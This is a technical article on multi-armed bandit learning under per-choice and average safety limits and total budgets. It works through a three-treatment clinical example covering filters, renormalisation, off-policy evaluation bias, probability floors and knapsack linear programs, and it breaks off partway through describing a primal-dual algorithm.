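# Choosing under safety and budget limits in multi-armed bandits

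## The problem and its vocabulary

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of the option it picked. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of these machines can find out what each one pays only by playing it. Clinical trials were the original application. A doctor who gives a patient one drug never finds out how that patient would have done on another, but still has to decide what to give the next patient. Websites face the same problem when choosing which headline or advertisement to show.

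*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version of the problem. A learner has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks an arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has its own reward distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the learner. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible in total.

Often the learner also sees some information about the case before it chooses, such as a visitor's location or a patient's blood tests. This information is called the context. The best option may depend on the context, so the learner looks for a policy, which is a rule that assigns a choice to each context. Context can affect whether an option is safe as well as how good it is. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose inflammation makes a drug very useful but whose weak kidneys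 make the usual dose too toxic.

Now take three treatments with the following true averages per use. The harm rate is the chance that one use injures the patient.

| Option | Reward | Cost | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If only reward counted, A would be the right pick every time, but the learner does not see this table. To estimate the entries, it has to try options that may turn out badly (exploration), yet it earns the most reward by choosing whichever option looks best so far (exploitation). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats the bandit as the simplest setting in which these two aims compete.

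A learner that only exploits can get stuck permanently on an inferior option. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) ran ten thousand simulations with three options whose success rates were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and found that such a "greedy" learner did not always settle on the best one. Suppose the 0.7 option succeeds on its first two tries. Its estimate rises above 0.5, the starting estimate for the untried options. Further tries pull the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the learner has no reason to try the others.

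The standard measure of such losses is regret. Without limits, it is the reward that the best option would have brought over all the rounds, minus the mean rewards of the options the learner actually picked:

R(T) = μ\*·T − Σ μ(aₜ)

Here μ\* is the mean reward of the best option and μ(aₜ) is that of the option picked in round t. Each use of B adds 0.3 to regret and each use of C adds 0.6. Slivkins proves that a learner that runs a fixed-length trial and then commits to the winner can keep regret to roughly T^(2/3), while one that adapts its exploration to the results so far can keep it to roughly √(KT). No learner can improve on √(KT) in every case. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and K, the two bounds are 10,000 and 1,000.

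### Two ways of choosing

Two selection rules recur throughout the literature, and an example from Russo and colleagues shows how differently they behave. A learner has three options: a good one with 600 successes in 1,000 tries, a poor one with 400 in 1,000, and a nearly untried one with 2 in 5.

Upper-confidence-bound selection picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the option's average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as its tries accumulate. In the version called UCB1, as Slivkins presents it, the margin after n tries is √(2 ln T / n), wide enough that the true mean almost certainly lies below the bound. With T at 10,000, the bounds are about 0.74 for the good option, 0.54 for the poor one and 2.32 for the barely tried one, so the learner picks the barely tried one. If that option's average stayed at 0.4, the learner would keep picking it until it had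 about 160 tries, when its bound would fall below 0.74. An option can have a high bound because it has done well or because it has had few tries. Barring ties, the record so far fully determines the choice, so the selection probability, the chance that the learner picks a given option in a given round, is 1 for the option with the highest bound and 0 for every other.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses chance instead. For each option, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the true success rate, given the record so far. In each round it draws one value at random from each distribution, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's distribution with the new success or failure. For the three options above, Russo and colleagues report selection probabilities of about 0.82 for the good option, 0 for the poor one and 0.18 for the untried one, assuming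 the learner starts from the belief that all success rates are equally likely. An option's selection probability equals the probability, on the evidence so far, that it is the best one, which is why *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) also calls the method "probability matching".

So the same record gives the three options selection probabilities of 0, 0 and 1 under UCB1, and 0.82, 0 and 0.18 under Thompson sampling. The difference matters when the third option is excluded. UCB1 then selects the option with the next-highest bound. Under Thompson sampling, the excluded option's probability of 0.18 has to be reassigned, either by renormalising the other probabilities or by giving it to a fixed replacement.

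### How limits differ

In a constrained bandit, as defined in *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026), the learner observes a reward and a cost for each limit after every pick. A "cost" can be money, toxicity or anything else that should stay low. In each round, the learner chooses a mixture, which gives each option a probability of being picked. A mixture satisfies a limit if its expected cost is at or below a threshold. The options or mixtures that satisfy every limit make up the feasible set. For the three treatments, let the budget be 0.5 per round and the harm limit 0.05.

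The most consequential distinction is between a per-choice limit, which every chosen option must satisfy, and an average limit, which applies to the mean over a mixture of options or over many rounds. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) studies both. It motivates the average limit by the lower reward under the per-choice limit, since a learner that must keep every choice within the limit often becomes very cautious.

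Even a per-choice limit usually applies to an expected value, so a single round can still go wrong. B satisfies the harm limit but injures one patient in fifty. Similarly, if B's cost were normally distributed with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16 rounds in 100 would cost more than 0.5. Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore limit the realised cost, the one that actually occurs, and require it to stay under the threshold with a probability that the user sets. They are concerned with choices that change the spread of outcomes as well as the mean, as a higher drug dose may do. Two doses can both pass a test on expected toxicity while one of them produces far more bad rounds.

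Limits also differ in whether they renew. A per-round limit applies afresh in each round. A total budget is a fixed amount for all rounds, and once it runs out the learner must stop or do nothing; the literature calls this case "bandits with knapsacks". Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, point out that a learner cannot exceed a total budget, because spending stops when it runs out, but can exceed a limit that holds only in expectation. Which form fits depends on the application. A shop with limited stock has a total budget. *Online Budget Allocation with Censored Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2025) argues for per-round budgets where a system must decide which language model should answer each incoming prompt, weighing cost against quality.

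A total budget does not restrict timing, which is mostly harmless when the budget is for money. With a stock of 300 and 600 rounds, a clinic can use A a hundred times and then B five hundred times, or mix them throughout, and it spends 300 either way. The order matters more for harm. If A comes first, the harm rate averages 0.033 over the whole run, which is within the limit, but it is 0.10 for the first hundred patients. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, describe the reverse pattern, in which a learner "banks" cautious rounds to offset risky ones later. They consider this unsuitable wherever a limit must hold in every round, so they count only positive violation, in which safe rounds cannot offset unsafe ones.

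The problem also depends on what the learner knows at the start. If someone already knows the costs and harm rates, a filter can remove or replace any option that would break a limit before it is carried out. The remaining problem is close to an ordinary bandit with some options missing. Slivkins describes research on such "sleeping" options, where the fair comparison is with the best fixed ranking, which always picks the highest-ranked option available. Versions of UCB1 work well in this setting.

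The problem is harder when the learner knows the threshold but has to discover which options meet it. Pacchiano and colleagues explain why a per-choice limit of this kind has no solution in a plain bandit. The learner can find out an option's harm rate only by using it, and that first use may already break the limit. A known-safe option, one that satisfies the limit from the start, does not help by itself, because using it reveals nothing about the others. One way around this is to rely on a known relation between options, so that results at a low dose give information about a slightly higher one. Another is to limit the average harm rate instead, though this can permit some use of even a very harmful option. If a clinic already knows that C has a harm rate of 0.01, it can give an untried treatment in about one round in 25, use C in the rest, and stay within an average harm rate of 0.05,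 even if the new treatment injures every patient who receives it.

The last difference is between hard limits, which are enforced before the learner acts, and soft limits, which penalize the learner afterward. The simplest hard method is a filter. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes one for reinforcement learning, the wider field in which choices also change the situation the learner faces next. It does so because a policy can meet a cumulative budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. The filter alters each proposed action until the action's cost falls below a threshold that depends on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context. One soft method is a shadow price, a learned penalty that is subtracted from the reward.

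Theorists define "hard" and "soft" enforcement somewhat differently, which causes confusion. For Gangrade and Saligrama, hard enforcement means zero violation in all rounds with high probability, which requires a known-safe option. Soft enforcement means that total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average violation per round approaches zero. Bollini and colleagues make a similar distinction, but their hard limit applies to the mixture in each round, so a patient can still receive a treatment that exceeds the limit. For example, a mixture that gives A to one patient in six and B to the rest would satisfy a hard harm limit of 0.05 in every round, even though each patient who received A faced a risk of 0.10.

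### What the limits leave in the example

A harm limit of 0.05 on every choice rules out A, whose harm rate is 0.10. B and C are both allowed and within the budget, and B has the higher reward. The best policy is therefore to always use B, which gives a reward of 0.50 per round and leaves 0.1 of the budget unspent.

If the limits apply only on average, A can be used again some of the time. Suppose we choose A with probability p and B otherwise. The expected harm rate is 0.02 + 0.08p, which stays within 0.05 if p is at most 3/8. The expected cost is 0.4 + 0.6p, which stays within 0.5 only if p is at most 1/6. The budget is therefore the binding limit, and the best mixture chooses A with probability 1/6, for an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.55.

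Adding C does not help. Moving a small probability x from B to C lowers the reward by 0.3x and the cost by 0.3x. The lower cost makes room to move another 0.5x from B to A, which adds back only 0.15x of reward.

| Limits in force | A | B | Reward | Cost | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| Harm, on every choice | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Harm, on average | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.050 |
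| Harm and cost, on average | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.033 |

Finding such a mixture is a linear program, a standard problem of maximising a sum under linear limits. Pacchiano and colleagues show that with m average limits the learner never needs to mix more than m + 1 options. Two limits could therefore have required three treatments, but two are enough here because the mixture stays below the harm limit. Without limits, a learner built on confidence bounds always gives one option probability 1, but it may have to randomise when the limits are averages.

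Raising the expected reward per patient from 0.50 to 0.55 also raises the expected number of injuries. Over 600 patients, we would expect B alone to harm 12 and the mixture to harm 20, 10 of them among the 100 who receive A. The mixture would also be expected to yield 30 more units of reward. Each policy is "safe" under its own limit.

When there are limits, regret means the reward lost compared with the best policy that respects the same limits. A learner that always uses B therefore has no regret under the per-choice harm limit and regret of 0.05 per round under the two average limits. A learner that always uses A collects more reward than either benchmark, so its regret is negative. For this reason, researchers also report violation, which is the amount by which a limit is exceeded, summed over rounds. Over 600 rounds, always using A would overspend by 300 and exceed the harm limit by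 30 expected injuries.

### Open questions and kinds of evidence

Removing A from the list leaves several questions open. How does the exclusion change the probabilities with which the learner picks B and C, and what it can still find out about A? Can a learner that maximises reward get around the exclusion, for example by causing the same harm through an option that the filter allows? Which methods can handle a safety limit and a budget together, when both draw on the same few rounds of exploration?

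Evidence on these questions comes from proofs, simulations, recorded data and field deployments. A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, such as reward distributions that never change, but does not guarantee anything where those assumptions fail. Because the researcher sets the true harm rates in a simulation, they can calculate regret and violation exactly, but they cannot show that real harm rates behave that way. Tests on recorded data use real outcomes, though the record usually includes results only for the options chosen at the time. Field deployments test a learner on real people or goods, where the true values are unknown and it is hard to know what another rule would have done.

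## What excluding an option does to selection probabilities and data

Suppose the learner selects treatments A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A filter then forbids A because its harm rate of 0.10 exceeds the per-choice limit of 0.05. A's probability of 0.7 must be reassigned, and there are three common ways to do this.

The first is to drop A and renormalise, which means dividing each remaining probability by their sum. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define such a filter for reinforcement learning (the "RL" of the title):

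q(a) = p(a) / Z if a is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the learner's policy before any options are excluded, q is the policy applied to patients, and Z is the sum of p over the permitted options. In the example, Z is 0.3, so B is selected with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

The second way is a fallback, in which the filter substitutes a fixed option, such as B, whenever the learner picks A. The third way is to discard the learned probabilities and solve the linear program again for the best mixture that satisfies the limits, which here is B alone.

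| Method | A | B | C | Reward | Cost | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.075 |
| Drop A and renormalise | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.017 |
| Replace A with B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.019 |
| Replace A with C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.012 |
| Solve again | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.020 |

All four filtered versions satisfy the harm limit and the budget. The reward from replacement depends on which treatment is the fallback. If C is the only treatment the clinic knows to be safe, replacement gives a reward of 0.26, which is less than renormalising gives.

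Solving again gives the highest reward, 0.50, when the solver has the true averages. A real learner has only estimates, so if C happens to look better than B early on, the learner can get stuck on C, like the greedy learner described earlier, and earn a reward of 0.20. The other two methods still choose each treatment some of the time.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares masking, which removes unsafe actions from the learner's choices, with replacement and with projection, which moves an unsafe action to a nearby safe one. Replacement did best in its benchmarks. The learners trained with these filters in place, on tasks where actions have lasting effects, so the ranking may not apply to bandits. Projection makes sense for ordered options such as doses, but it tends to put the action right on the border of the safe set, where a small numerical error can make it unsafe.

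### When to keep the ratios

Renormalising keeps the ratios among the surviving options, so B is still twice as likely as C after the filter.

Renormalising after removing an option preserves the ratios between the remaining probabilities, which is right if someone chose those ratios on purpose. For example, a trial that assigns patients to B and C in a two-to-one ratio should keep that ratio for patients who cannot take A. Renormalising is also right for a softmax policy, which gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, because it gives exactly the probabilities the policy would have produced if the removed option had never been on the list.

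Thompson sampling does not have this property. In the earlier example from Russo and colleagues, the good, poor and barely tried options had selection probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. If a filter forbids the good option, renormalising gives nearly all the probability to the barely tried one. But if the learner draws a value for each of the two remaining options and picks the higher, it chooses the barely tried option only about 54% of the time. The poor option had a probability near zero because its draw almost never beat the good option's, and that comparison is irrelevant once the good option is excluded. With Thompson sampling, it is therefore better to apply the filter before comparing the draws.

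Renormalising also goes wrong when little probability is left. Suppose the learned probabilities were 0.98, 0.005 and 0.015, and the first option is excluded. The last two probabilities remain only because of exploration, but renormalising raises them to 0.25 and 0.75, so three in four patients receive C, the worst treatment. Upper-confidence-bound selection may give the forbidden option probability 1, in which case Z is 0 and the formula is undefined.

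Removing a safe, cheap option can also break an average limit, even though every remaining option was already on the list. The best mixture under the two average limits was A with probability 1/6 and B with probability 5/6. If B runs out one day, renormalising gives A to everyone, which breaks both limits. Replacing B with C stays within both limits but earns only 0.30. Solving again gives A with probability 4/9 and C otherwise, which meets both limits exactly and earns about 0.47. Under average limits, the clinic therefore has to check the new mixture or solve for it again.

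### What a zero probability does to the record

Clinics and websites often use past records to estimate how a different policy would have done. The standard tool is the inverse-propensity estimator, which weights each recorded result by how much more or less often the new policy would have made that choice. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study what happens to it when the old policy never tried some options. Leaving out the context, the estimator is

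V̂ = (1/n) Σ [π_new(aᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ)] · rᵢ

where n is the number of records, aᵢ is the option picked in record i, rᵢ is its reward, and π_old and π_new are the selection probabilities under the old and new policies.

Suppose the records come from the filter that replaced A with B, so the old probabilities of A, B and C are 0, 0.9 and 0.1. To evaluate a policy that always uses B, we give each B record a weight of 1/0.9 and each C record a weight of 0. The expected estimate is 0.9 × (1/0.9) × 0.5 = 0.50, which is correct.

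Now use the same record to evaluate the learner's unfiltered policy of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. B contributes 0.2 × 0.5 and C contributes 0.1 × 0.2, for a total of 0.12. The true value is 0.68. The missing 0.56 is A's share, 0.7 × 0.8, and no record exists to supply it. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

bias = −Σ π_new(a) · μ(a), summed over the options that the old policy never tried

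where μ(a) is the option's mean reward and, if there are contexts, the sum is averaged over them. The sample size does not appear in the formula. A million more patients would leave the estimate at 0.12.

The estimator treats every untried option as if its reward were zero. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is pessimistic, so A looks bad. But if the clinic scores outcomes as losses by subtracting 1 from every reward, B is worth −0.5 and C −0.8, while the estimate for always using A is 0, the best possible score. The estimator now ranks the forbidden treatment first, using the same records. In tests on an image-classification dataset, Sachdeva and colleagues found that shifting rewards this way badly damaged policies trained with the plain estimator. They also prove that, even with unlimited data, training on such records can select a policy that falls short of the best one. The shortfall can equal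 the full reward range times the largest probability that any candidate policy puts on untried options.

The same arithmetic is more worrying for harm, because zero is the best possible harm rate. If the clinic uses the filtered record to estimate the harm rate of always giving A, the estimate is exactly 0, because no patient received A under the filter and so the record contains no injuries from it.

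This kind of gap is easy to detect. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the average weight and the probability that the new policy puts on untried options add up to 1 in expectation. The unfiltered policy's average weight is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so there is no data for 70% of its choices.

### What can still be estimated

Collecting more records under the same filter does not show what an option it always excludes would have done. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) includes a proof that two worlds can produce identical records and still differ in what the untried option would have done. Learning about that option requires either trying it or assuming a link between it and the options already tried.

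Without either, bounds are still possible. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, argues that when part of the data is missing, the only honest results are bounds or values for a restricted class of policies. In the example, A's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the unfiltered policy has a value between 0.12 and 0.82. That range contains the true value of 0.68, but also the value of every filtered policy in the table above, so it can't show whether the filter reduces reward.

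Comparing two policies can be easier than estimating the value of either. Suppose two policies both give A to 70% of patients, but the first gives B to the rest and the second gives C. The filtered record does not show how good either policy is, but the first is better by 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09, because A's unknown contribution cancels. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) applies this idea to policies for choosing tools, and keeps the existing choice wherever the record cannot support a comparison. The method is very cautious, and with conservative error margins it did not certify an automatic upgrade in any of 15 runs on public data.

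Sachdeva and colleagues tested three broader remedies on the image dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset. The first drops the untried options from the new policy and renormalises the remaining probabilities. This removes the bias but performed poorly, probably because it often removed the best option too. The second fills in the missing rewards with either the lowest possible value or a model's prediction. Predictions worked well when the model was good, but much less well as the researchers removed its input features. The third, which they recommend, caps the total probability that the new policy may give to untried options. It did well throughout.

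Their ranking depends on the untried options being available and perhaps good. When a safety filter caused the gap, a cap that allows some use of untried options would let the new policy give A to some patients. Only the first remedy is consistent with the filter, and it rules out nothing the clinic was allowed to do.

A filter can create a more severe gap by leaving only one choice. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) separates the usual case, in which the old policy still randomises among some options, from two harder ones: a policy that always makes the same choice in a given context, and an option that nobody has tried in any context. In the example, solving again produces both harder cases because it always picks B, so the record has no data on C either, although C is permitted.

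If the filter depends on the patient, it may be possible to recover some information about A. Suppose the filter forbids A below a certain kidney-function score. Patients just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, but only those above it can get A. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) builds an estimator from such comparisons. It requires average outcomes to change smoothly across the cut-off. To estimate effects for patients far from the cut-off, it also requires the difference between treatments to be the same for everyone. The paper applies the estimator to coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace, where the second assumption may be tolerable. That assumption is false for a drug that gets more toxic as kidney function falls, and that toxicity is presumably why the clinic has a cut-off. The method also cannot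 be used if the filter forbids A for every patient.

### Which probability to log

All of these calculations require the probability of the patient receiving the treatment after the filter is applied, not the learner's own probability, which is usually easier to save because the learner computes it.

Under the fallback rule, the learner picks B with probability 0.2, but patients receive it with probability 0.9. If the log contains 0.2, each B record gets a weight of 5 when the clinic evaluates a policy that always uses B. With a mean reward of 0.5 for B, the expected estimate is 0.9 × 5 × 0.5 = 2.25, although the maximum possible reward is 1. C's logged probability of 0.1 happens to be correct, so C's estimate is unaffected, and the comparison between B and C is badly wrong. The clinic can detect the error here from the average weight, which is 4.5 when it should be at most about 1.

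This problem is common in industry. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation for Learning to Rank with Business Rules*, by Jakimov, Buchholz and colleagues, describes ranking systems in which business rules or bugs change a model's output before users see it. The usual estimators assume that users saw what the model's scores implied. When the filter depends on context, the log must record the final probability for each case. For example, one patient may have had a 0.9 chance of receiving B because A was forbidden, while the next had a 0.2 chance because A was allowed.

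### When a little sampling is worth it

How much use of A would have repaired the record? Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give an answer for yes-or-no outcomes. They measure error as squared bias plus variance. Leaving an option out causes bias, which stays the same however long the record gets. Including it at a very low probability causes variance, because the few records it produces get enormous weights, but variance shrinks as records accumulate. They prove that including an option is sure to reduce the error if its probability in the old policy exceeds

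1 / (μ · (n·Pr(x) + 1))

where μ is the chance of a "yes" and Pr(x) is the share of cases with the context in question.

With a single context, let p be the option's probability under the new policy and q its probability under the old one. Leaving the option out adds p²μ² to the error. If the terms for the other options stay the same, including it adds at most (p²μ/q − p²μ²)/n, which is smaller whenever q is above 1/(μ(n + 1)). This threshold does not depend on p, so the clinic does not need to know how heavily a future policy will use the option.

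If we treat A's reward of 0.8 as a success rate, the threshold over 600 patients is about 0.002, or between one and two patients. For a context that covers only 1% of patients, it is 0.18. For estimating A's harm rate of 0.10, the threshold over all 600 is about 0.017, or ten patients, one of whom we would expect to be injured. At the threshold, the expected number of "yes" outcomes is always just under one, so a clinic that relies on this guarantee to measure a harm should expect to cause about one instance of it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so less sampling may still help.

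Leaving options out can also help for purely statistical reasons. Douglas and colleagues simulated a system with 100,000 options and a new policy that spreads its choices over the 200 it rates highest. Among old policies that spread their choices evenly over a shortlist, the best used 181 options with 1,000 records and 249 with 100,000. On the smaller sample, its error was about a fiftieth of that of the best softmax policy, which gives every option at least a tiny probability. Still, low error does not always mean useful data. As Douglas and colleagues point out, an old policy that never tries anything the new one would choose gives an estimate of zero with no variance, but provides no information about the new policy.

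### Probability floors

Even without a filter, a learner can stop collecting data on an option if it becomes confident that another is better. A probability floor prevents this by keeping every permitted option's selection probability above a minimum. Researchers running health studies often insist on one. *Power Constrained Bandits* (Yao, Brunskill and colleagues, 2020) considers phone apps that prompt people to exercise. The study has to both help its participants and find out whether the prompts work. The second aim requires enough statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists.

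For a choice between sending a prompt and not sending one, they derive the floor

π_min = (1 − √(1 − 4Δ)) / 2

where Δ rises with the noise in the data and the power required, and falls with the number of participants and the size of the effect. If Δ is 0.09, for example, the floor is 0.1. If it is above 0.25 there is no solution, and even tossing a coin each time would not give the study enough power. Under their assumptions about the data, a large study will reach the required power if every selection probability stays between π_min and 1 − π_min. How the learner chooses within that range does not matter.

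Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, extend the approach to several options and to prompts that lose their effect with repetition. Their clipping rule finds the permitted probabilities closest to the learner's own:

minimise Σ |p(a) − p′(a)|, subject to Σ p′(a) = 1 and p_min ≤ p′(a) ≤ p_max

For K options, p_max can be at most 1 − (K − 1)·p_min. With a floor of 0.05 for each of three treatments, a rule that puts all its probability on B becomes 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Sometimes more than one solution is equally close to the original probabilities. With a floor of 0.15, for example, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 could become either 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15 or 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The software has to choose one and log it.

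The price is some reward. Yao and colleagues prove that if a learner's regret over T rounds is at most R(T), a version with a floor can keep it to

R(π_max·T) + (1 − π_max)·T

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The floor changes the learner's choice in at most a fraction 1 − π_max of the rounds, and each change costs at most 1. In the rest the learner behaves as it would have anyway. To make this work for many kinds of learner, their method shows the learner only the rounds in which it got its own choice, while the researchers keep all the data. Li and colleagues prove a matching bound for several options, with the second term multiplied by the range of possible rewards.

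That second term grows in proportion to T, faster than the √(KT) of an ordinary learner, but it is calculated as if every forced choice incurred the largest possible loss. With A forbidden, a floor of 0.05 on B and C, and 600 rounds, the term is 30, while the actual loss from giving C to 5% of patients is 600 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 9. The floor can also be lower in a longer study. In Li and colleagues' formula, the required floor is proportional to 1/T, so the number of forced uses per participant stays the same however long the study runs. The linear term disappears if the learner is compared with the best policy that obeys the same floor.

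In simulations of an exercise app with 20 users over 90 days, Yao and colleagues found that only learners with a floor reached the target power of 0.8. For one of the algorithms, the floor reduced each user's steps by about 100 a day. The simulated users' behaviour followed equations the researchers wrote.

### When the floor and the filter conflict

A floor that covers all three treatments would make A selectable again. Suppose the clinic filters first, selects only B, and then applies a floor of 0.05 to all three. Of 600 patients, 30 now receive A, and we would expect three of them to be injured, compared with 0.6 if they had received B. This increase is hard to see in the averages, because the mean reward is still 0.50 and the mean harm rate is 0.0235, well under 0.05.

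If the limit applies on average, the floor on A can use the slack. If it applies to every choice, A must be excluded despite the floor. The floor benefits whoever analyses the data later, while the 30 patients bear the risk, and a filter that lets through one forbidden choice in twenty does not enforce a per-choice limit. Applying the filter first, and then the floor over the permitted options only, gives selection probabilities of 0, 0.95 and 0.05 and a reward of 0.485. The version for several options that Yao and colleagues sketch already gives each option its own floor, so A's can be zero. For risky but permitted treatments, Li and colleagues suggest a lower floor than their formula gives, because the formula is conservative.

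With A's floor at zero, the clinic can still compare B with C, but it can no longer compare A with either, notice if a new formulation makes A safer, or check whether the original harm estimate was right. If a regulator later raises the limit to 0.12, A becomes permissible, but the clinic's 600 records contain nothing about it. Any case for bringing A back would need data from elsewhere.

An option dropped for lack of money leaves better data. If the clinic stops using A halfway through because the budget is running low, it still has the results from the first half. It can use them to estimate how A would have done in the second half, as long as the patients and the treatment have not changed.

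## Proofs about a total budget

When a clinic drops A because money is running low, the exclusion depends on the clinic's own earlier choices. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013; expanded journal version 2018) introduced the standard model of this situation. The name refers to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

The model adds a fixed stock of one or more resources to the basic bandit, and the learner knows the number of rounds T in advance. Each option has a fixed distribution over its reward and the amount of each resource it uses. These values all lie between 0 and 1, and reward and resource use can depend on each other. For example, a shop that offers an item at a price of 0.7 either sells it and earns 0.7, or keeps it and earns nothing.

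The process stops in the first round in which total use of some resource exceeds its budget, and the reward from that round does not count. Stopping just before the budget could be exceeded makes almost no difference, since it changes the budget by at most one unit. Time is also a resource, with a budget of T rounds. The learner can do nothing for a round, which earns no reward and uses no resource except time.

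Let the clinic have 1,000 rounds and a budget of 500, and leave the harm limit aside for now.

### Why the best plan is usually a mixture

| Plan | Rounds used | Money spent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A until the money runs out | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| B throughout | 1,000 | 400 | 500 |
| C throughout | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| A in one round in six, B otherwise | 1,000 | 500 | 550 |

C gives the most reward per unit of money. With no limit on rounds, it would be the best choice, because 500 would pay for 5,000 rounds of it and earn a total reward of 1,000. With only 1,000 rounds, using C alone leaves most of the money unspent. Using A alone spends all the money by the halfway point, so the last 500 patients get nothing. The mixture uses up both the money and the rounds.

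To find it, let x(a) be the number of rounds given to option a, with mean reward r(a) and mean cost c(a), and solve the linear program

maximise Σ x(a)·r(a), subject to Σ x(a)·c(a) ≤ 500, Σ x(a) ≤ 1,000 and x(a) ≥ 0

With limits on money and time, the clinic again never needs more than two options. In other problems, the gain from mixing options can be much larger. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give an example with d resources and d options, where each option earns 1 per round and uses only its own resource. Sticking to one option earns B, the stock of each resource, while rotating through all the options earns d times as much.

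The best policy would also react to how much money is left at each moment. Badanidiyuru and colleagues doubt that anyone can compute it efficiently, even knowing all the true averages. They prove that its expected reward never exceeds the optimum of the linear program, so they measure regret against that optimum, which is 550 for the clinic.

### A price for money

The proof relies on shadow prices. Suppose we charge the clinic λ for each unit of money it spends. A is then worth 0.8 − λ per round and B is worth 0.5 − 0.4λ. At λ = 0.5, A and B are both worth 0.3, while C is worth only 0.15. This price is also the value of an extra unit of money, which would let the clinic switch 1/0.6 rounds from B to A and gain 0.3 from each, for a total of 0.5.

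The remaining 0.3 is the price of a round. At these prices, the clinic's initial stock is worth 1,000 × 0.3 + 500 × 0.5 = 550, which equals the optimum. The reward so far plus the value of the remaining money and rounds therefore starts at 550. Using A adds 0.8 in reward and uses up 0.3 + 0.5 in resources, so on average this sum does not change. B also leaves it unchanged, C lowers it by 0.15, and doing nothing lowers it by 0.3. Since no choice raises the sum on average, no policy can have an expected total reward above 550.

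The same accounting explains why the simpler plans earn less. Using B throughout leaves 100 units of money unused, worth 0.5 each, for a loss of 50. Using A until the money runs out leaves 500 rounds unused, worth 0.3 each, for a loss of 150.

A price alone does not determine the mixture, however. A learner that maximises reward minus priced cost always picks A at a price of 0.49 and always picks B at 0.51. At exactly 0.5 it is indifferent, because every mixture of A and B scores the same. The share of one in six comes from the requirement to spend exactly 500. A learner therefore has to either compute the mixture directly or keep adjusting the price so that it alternates between A and B in the right proportion.

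### Two ways to learn the mixture

Agrawal and Devanur proposed a method of the first kind in 2014. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) calls it UcbBwK. In each round, the learner computes an upper confidence bound on every option's reward and a lower confidence bound on its cost. It solves the linear program with these optimistic bounds and a slightly reduced budget, draws an option from the resulting mixture, and updates the bounds with what it observes.

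Like UCB1, this method favours options with few tries, because its estimates of their rewards and costs are both optimistic. Optimism about costs is tolerable because of the hard stop. If the learner underestimates a cost, the money runs out sooner, but the clinic does not go into debt.

The reduced budget is a safety margin against running out early. The learner plans to spend only a fraction 1 − η of the money, where

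η = 3·(√(K·ln(KdT)/B) + K·(ln(KdT))²/B)

and d is the number of resources, including time. If we count doing nothing as a fourth option, η is about 2.7 for the clinic. The margin would be larger than the whole budget, so the proof does not cover a trial this small. With a million rounds and a budget of 500,000, η is about 0.04.

The second method adjusts prices. Badanidiyuru and colleagues call their version PrimalDualBwK, because in the language of linear programming the mixture solves the "primal" problem and the prices solve the "dual" one. They first rescale the resources so that all have the same budget, which makes each of the clinic's rounds use half a unit of time out of 500. The learner then proceeds as follows:

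1. Use every option once, and set the price of every resource to 1.
2. For each option, divide the upper bound on its reward by the priced lower bound on the resources it uses.
3. Pick the option with the highest ratio.
4. Multiply each resource's price by (1 + ε)^ℓ, where ℓ is the lower bound on how much of it the chosen option uses and ε = √(ln d / B).
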